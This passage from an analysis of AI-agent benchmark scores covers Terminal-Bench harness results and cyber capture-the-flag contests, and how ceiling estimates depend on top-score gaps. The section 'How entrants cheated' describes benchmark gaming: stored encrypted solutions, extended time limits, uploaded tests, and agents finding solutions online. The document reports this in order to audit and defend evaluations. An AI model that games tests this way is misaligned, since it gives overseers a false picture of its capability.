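| Expected best of five | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| Best score | 79.8 | 75.3 |
| Top-two gap | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Estimated gain from the last team | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Estimated ceiling, a = 0.5 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| Estimated ceiling, a = 1 | 84.3 | 75.9 |
| Estimated ceiling, a = 2 | 88.8 | 76.5 |
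| Estimated ceiling, a = 4 | 97.8 | 77.7 |
| Expected best after five more teams | 81.0 to 81.5 | 75.5 |

Dropping one entry lowers the average by 1.1 points, but it lowers the estimated ceiling by 8.4 points for a = 1 and by 20 points for a = 4. Cheating distorts estimates of the best possible score far more than it distorts averages, because a successful cheat usually ends up at the top of the list.

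The expected best of five falls by 2.6 points. It is less sensitive than the ceiling because it averages over 252 groups of harnesses, half of which do not include ForgeCode. The estimated gain from a fifth team, also averaged over groups, falls from 0.80 to 0.46 points, while the estimated gain from the last team falls by 85%. An analyst who doubts the top score can therefore rely more on the results for smaller groups.

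None of the ceilings in the right-hand column is very reliable. The 0.6-point gap is smaller than the 1.1 points a single task is worth, so the earlier procedure would give no estimate here.

A later result shows the danger of relying on such a small gap. Lee and colleagues had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite a harness, using the code, scores and records of earlier versions. The search started from Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA and produced a harness that scored 76.4 with Opus 4.6. That is 1.1 points above Capy, and above the estimated ceilings of 75.6 (exponent 0.5) and 75.9 (exponent 1).

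The search that produced the 76.4 built on two of the existing harnesses, so the score is not an independent draw from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues also searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, and a typical run of their method evaluates about 60 harnesses, so luck and tuning to these tasks may have raised the score. They checked for hard-coded solutions, which would catch crude tuning but not luck. The result is still a good reason not to report 75.9 as the model's ceiling.

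### How entrants cheated

The organisers score an attempt zero if the agent finds a loophole, such as a solution online. They remove the whole entry if whoever submitted the agent alters the test or gives the agent information about specific tasks.

Terminal-Bench's organisers found two problems with OB-1, an agent made by the company OpenBlock. On the first version of the test, OpenBlock gave OB-1 longer time limits than the rules allowed, and said it had not known this was forbidden. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1 returned to first place after OpenBlock resubmitted it with the correct limits, so the violation had not decided the ranking. OpenBlock also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. The organisers removed the agent for this, and the company apologised.

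Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded the tests for each task along with its agent, Pilot. The company said it did this by accident while converting its software for submission. The organisers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

The new rules require entrants to supply a full record of every successful attempt. An AI judge checks these records for signs of cheating, and entrants can challenge its findings. The organisers also planned to release the judge so that entrants could check their agents before submitting them.

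For Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder successor, the organisers changed the test itself. Before accepting a task, they run an agent that tries to cheat on it. They also check results in a separate system that the working agent cannot reach. Agents still have internet access, but the organisers tell them not to look for solutions and found this surprisingly effective.

### When the top of the scale is out of reach

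According to Snorkel AI, a company that hosts a copy of the leaderboard, version 2.0 dropped unreliable tasks and clarified others so that a capable agent could score nearly 100%. But in May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the faults. In 16 tasks, the instructions conflicted with the checking program. Twelve tasks had broken because outside software or web pages had changed, and eight allowed too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

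The faults kept some pass rates very low. Averaged over the agents tested, five tasks had pass rates of 0% to 15% in version 2.0 and more than 50% in version 2.1. On the task polyglot-c-py, the rate rose from 5% to 80% after the checking program was repaired. The old checks had often rejected agents' valid solutions to these five tasks.

By a rough calculation, this could lower the top of the scale to about 94.7. A harness would get that score if it passed these five tasks at their average rate in version 2.0, which was 6%, and solved every other task. The estimate of 97.8 for a = 4 is above that limit. The true limit could be higher, if a harness found the particular solutions that the old program accepted, or lower, because of faults in other tasks.

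Other repairs lowered scores. On the task overfull-hbox, the old checking program sometimes had no correct answer to compare with and accepted wrong ones. The task's average pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. So a few of the successes in version 2.0 did not reflect capability, and the scores were not strict lower bounds on it.

The repairs also affected harnesses unequally. The table uses figures for Opus 4.6 from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

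| Harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0 | 70.1 | +12.1 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 63.8 | +0.9 |

Claude Code gained the equivalent of 11 tasks with the same model and overtook Terminus 2, so faults in the test partly explain its last place among the ten harnesses. Nobody seems to have published version 2.1 scores for the other eight harnesses with this model, so their order and the gap between the top two on the repaired tasks are unknown.

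Buchanan and colleagues compared both versions using 19 combinations of model and harness. The rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.958), but some entries moved by up to three places. An evaluator who only wants to separate strong agents from weak ones could use either version, but an estimate of the ceiling depends on the difference between the top two scores, which a few repaired tasks can easily change.

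### How time limits affect the ceiling

All ten harnesses had the same time limits, but some ran out of time more often than others. With Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 did so in 81 of 445 attempts and Terminus-KIRA in 78, compared with 46 for Mux and 22 for Droid, according to simonw. Entrants could spend as much money as they liked. Terminus-KIRA's 445 attempts cost $714, and Terminus 2's cost $294.

Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus 2, but most of that lead disappeared with more time. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the lead fell from 30 points to 5. Terminus 2 could solve most of the additional tasks but needed longer.

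A ceiling estimated under the standard limit therefore applies only to that limit. An evaluator worried about an attacker who can run an agent for days should estimate the ceiling under a longer limit.

Memory and processing power also affect scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that in Anthropic's internal experiments, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous resource settings, which is more than the 4.5-point gap between ForgeCode and Capy. If two teams run the test on their own machines, part of the difference between their scores may come from the machines.

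### Smaller gaps for newer models

Differences between harnesses are smaller for later models. The next table compares each developer's own harness (Codex for OpenAI and Claude Code for Anthropic) with Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 come from Snorkel AI, and the rest from the official leaderboard.

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
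| GPT-5.4 | 77.3 | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 2.7 |

The drop between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be luck. The decline among the Claude models is less certain, because each difference has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Google's models fit the pattern less neatly. With Gemini 3 Pro, Terminus 2 led Google's own harness by 8.1 points, while with Gemini 3.1 Pro the two were within half a point of each other.

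By autumn 2026, the difference for OpenAI's newest model was close to zero. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4 in Codex, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives it 87.27 in Terminus 2. Two organisations ran these tests, so differences in their equipment may have hidden or created a small gap.

The test had become too easy for the newer models, so these scores don't show that newer models need less elicitation. The organisers introduced version 3.0 partly because scores on the older version had bunched into a narrow range. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, differ by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. Differences between harnesses could also widen on harder tasks. Two harnesses per model are too few to show how much a specialist team could add.

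### A hacking contest with four agents tied at the top

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, ran the capture-the-flag contests that Petrov and Volkov describe. *AI vs. Humans*, held with the training company Hack The Box in March 2025, gave teams 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. Seven AI agents competed for a prize pool of $7,500.

| Agent | Challenges solved, of 20 |
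|---|---|
| CAI | 19 |
| Palisade's adapted Claude Code | 19 |
| FCT | 19 |
| Imperturbable | 19 |
| Cyagent | 18 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 |

Palisade ran two of these agents, so the seven results come from six teams. Keeping only Palisade's better result leaves scores of 19, 19, 19, 19, 18 and 14. The gap between the top two scores is zero, so the estimated shortfall is zero for every exponent, and so is the estimated gain from a sixth team.

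Neither estimate is believable. If 10% of such teams could solve all 20 challenges, six independent teams would still all fall short of 20 53% of the time. With 95% confidence, we can say only that at most 39% of such teams would solve more than 19. A seventh comparable team would have had at most a one in seven chance of doing so.

The scoring scale limits the possible shortfall more firmly than the statistics do, because a team that solved 19 of 20 challenges can fall short by at most one. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20, so the last challenge was solvable. The company suggests that it may have required inspecting a program's memory as it ran, or untangling heavily obscured code, but has not confirmed either explanation. In either case, all the AI teams may have lacked the same tool or technique. We still can't infer much from this limit about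 how these agents would do on harder challenges.

The organisers had tried to avoid this problem by testing their React&Plan agent on older challenges to choose the difficulty, aiming for it to solve about half. It solved 70% in the contest and tied for last place among the AI agents. Because they had set the difficulty with one of the weakest agents, several others ran out of challenges to solve.

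The two accounts of the contest give different counts. Hack The Box reports eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges, while Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, four of which solved 19. Palisade drew six outside entrants, two of the 14 it had invited and four who came uninvited, but only five appear in Petrov and Volkov's results. If the sixth solved 19 challenges, its omission would explain both differences, but the gap would be zero either way.

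The tie also hides any benefit of extra effort. CAI spent about 500 hours on its agent and Imperturbable spent about 17, but both solved 19 challenges. So did Palisade's version of Claude Code, an existing product with a prompt adapted for such contests. A harder set of challenges could have separated the three.

Petrov and Volkov had expected the AI teams to do much worse, and they see the contest as evidence that outside teams can complement an organisation's own elicitation. But one of Palisade's own two agents tied for the best score, so the contest doesn't show that the outside teams got more out of AI than Palisade could. It is stronger evidence that organisations can easily underestimate what a different harness will do, since Palisade's own results ranged from 14 to 19.

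### A contest with four agents from two teams

Later that month, Palisade invited the same AI teams to *Cyber Apocalypse*, a five-day contest with 62 challenges of many kinds. Only one outside team took part. Its agent, CAI, solved 20 challenges, and three agents run by Palisade solved 5, 3 and 2.

If we treat the four agents as four teams, the top two are 15 challenges apart. The estimated ceiling is 27.5 challenges for an exponent of 0.5, 35 for 1 and 50 for 2. For an exponent of 4, the formula gives 80, more than the 62 available.

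Keeping one score per team leaves 20 and 5. The estimated ceilings stay the same, because they depend only on the gap, but the other results become much less certain:

| | Four agents as four teams | One score per team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next team beats 20, at most | 20% | 33% |
| Share of teams that would beat 20, at most (95% confidence) | 53% | 78% |
| Estimated gain from the last team | 3.75 challenges | 7.5 challenges |

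Even the corrected figures are misleading. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to communicate with another machine, and Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's harness was not built for this. Its agents could therefore reasonably attempt only about 21 challenges. The gap of 15 is partly due to this missing feature, which is unrelated to how rare near-ceiling teams are. If a better-equipped second team had solved 18 challenges, the estimated ceiling for an exponent of 1 would have been 22 instead of 35.

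The three Palisade agents also shared this limitation, so their low scores are not three independent pieces of evidence that the contest was hard. An analyst should describe this result as one serious attempt that solved 20 of 62 challenges. It is a useful lower bound on what AI agents could do in March 2025, but it can't be used to estimate a ceiling.

Petrov and Volkov do not name a common model for either contest. If teams could choose their own models, differences in their scores reflect the model as well as the elicitation, and neither contest has a single model whose ceiling we could estimate.

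### Preparing scores for analysis

Several problems in these three sets changed the results more than any choice of formula did. An analyst can check for them before calculating anything.

1. **Confirm the model.** Record the exact version that each team used and compare it with the logs. If an entry's version is uncertain, calculate the results with and without it.

2. **Keep one score per team.** Combine entries that share developers or most of their code. Decide beforehand which result counts, ideally by asking each team to name its final agent before the scored runs. Taking the better of two results afterwards, as above for Palisade, gives a team with two agents an advantage over a team with one.

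3. **Give every team the same budget.** Set limits on time, computing power and money, and run all the agents on the same equipment. Then rerun the top agents with much more time. If their scores rise substantially, state the time limit next to any estimate of the ceiling. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's organisers ran tasks with generous resources first, and then chose limits that did not affect the final results.

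4. **Audit the highest scores first.** Read the records of successful attempts by at least the top three teams, and look for downloaded solutions, altered tests and changed time limits. Three is the minimum because removing the leader makes the third-best score part of the new top-two gap. Run the submitted code again to see whether it reproduces the score.

5. **Check that every task is solvable.** Run a known correct solution through the checking program, and repeat this shortly before the contest in case outside software has changed. For version 2.1, the repairers aimed to give each known solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. After the contest, inspect every task that all teams failed. If a task turns out to be faulty, remove it for every team and recalculate the scores.

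6. **Use enough tasks, and make them hard enough.** Suppose five teams are equally likely to get any of the possible scores in a 40-point range. The top two then tie in 29% of contests with 20 tasks, 12% with 50 and 6% with 100. Repeated attempts at each task also make ties rarer. Set the difficulty with the strongest available agent, and include some tasks that it fails.

7. **Look for a known cause of each low score.** A harness that crashes or cannot connect to the machines it needs says little about the model. Let the team fix such faults before the scored runs. If the contest is over, report the fault and do not use that score in a top-two gap.

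8. **Publish the original scores with every exclusion.** If a disputed entry is among the top two, give the results with and without it, as in the ForgeCode table. A reader can then see how much of the estimated ceiling depends on that one decision.
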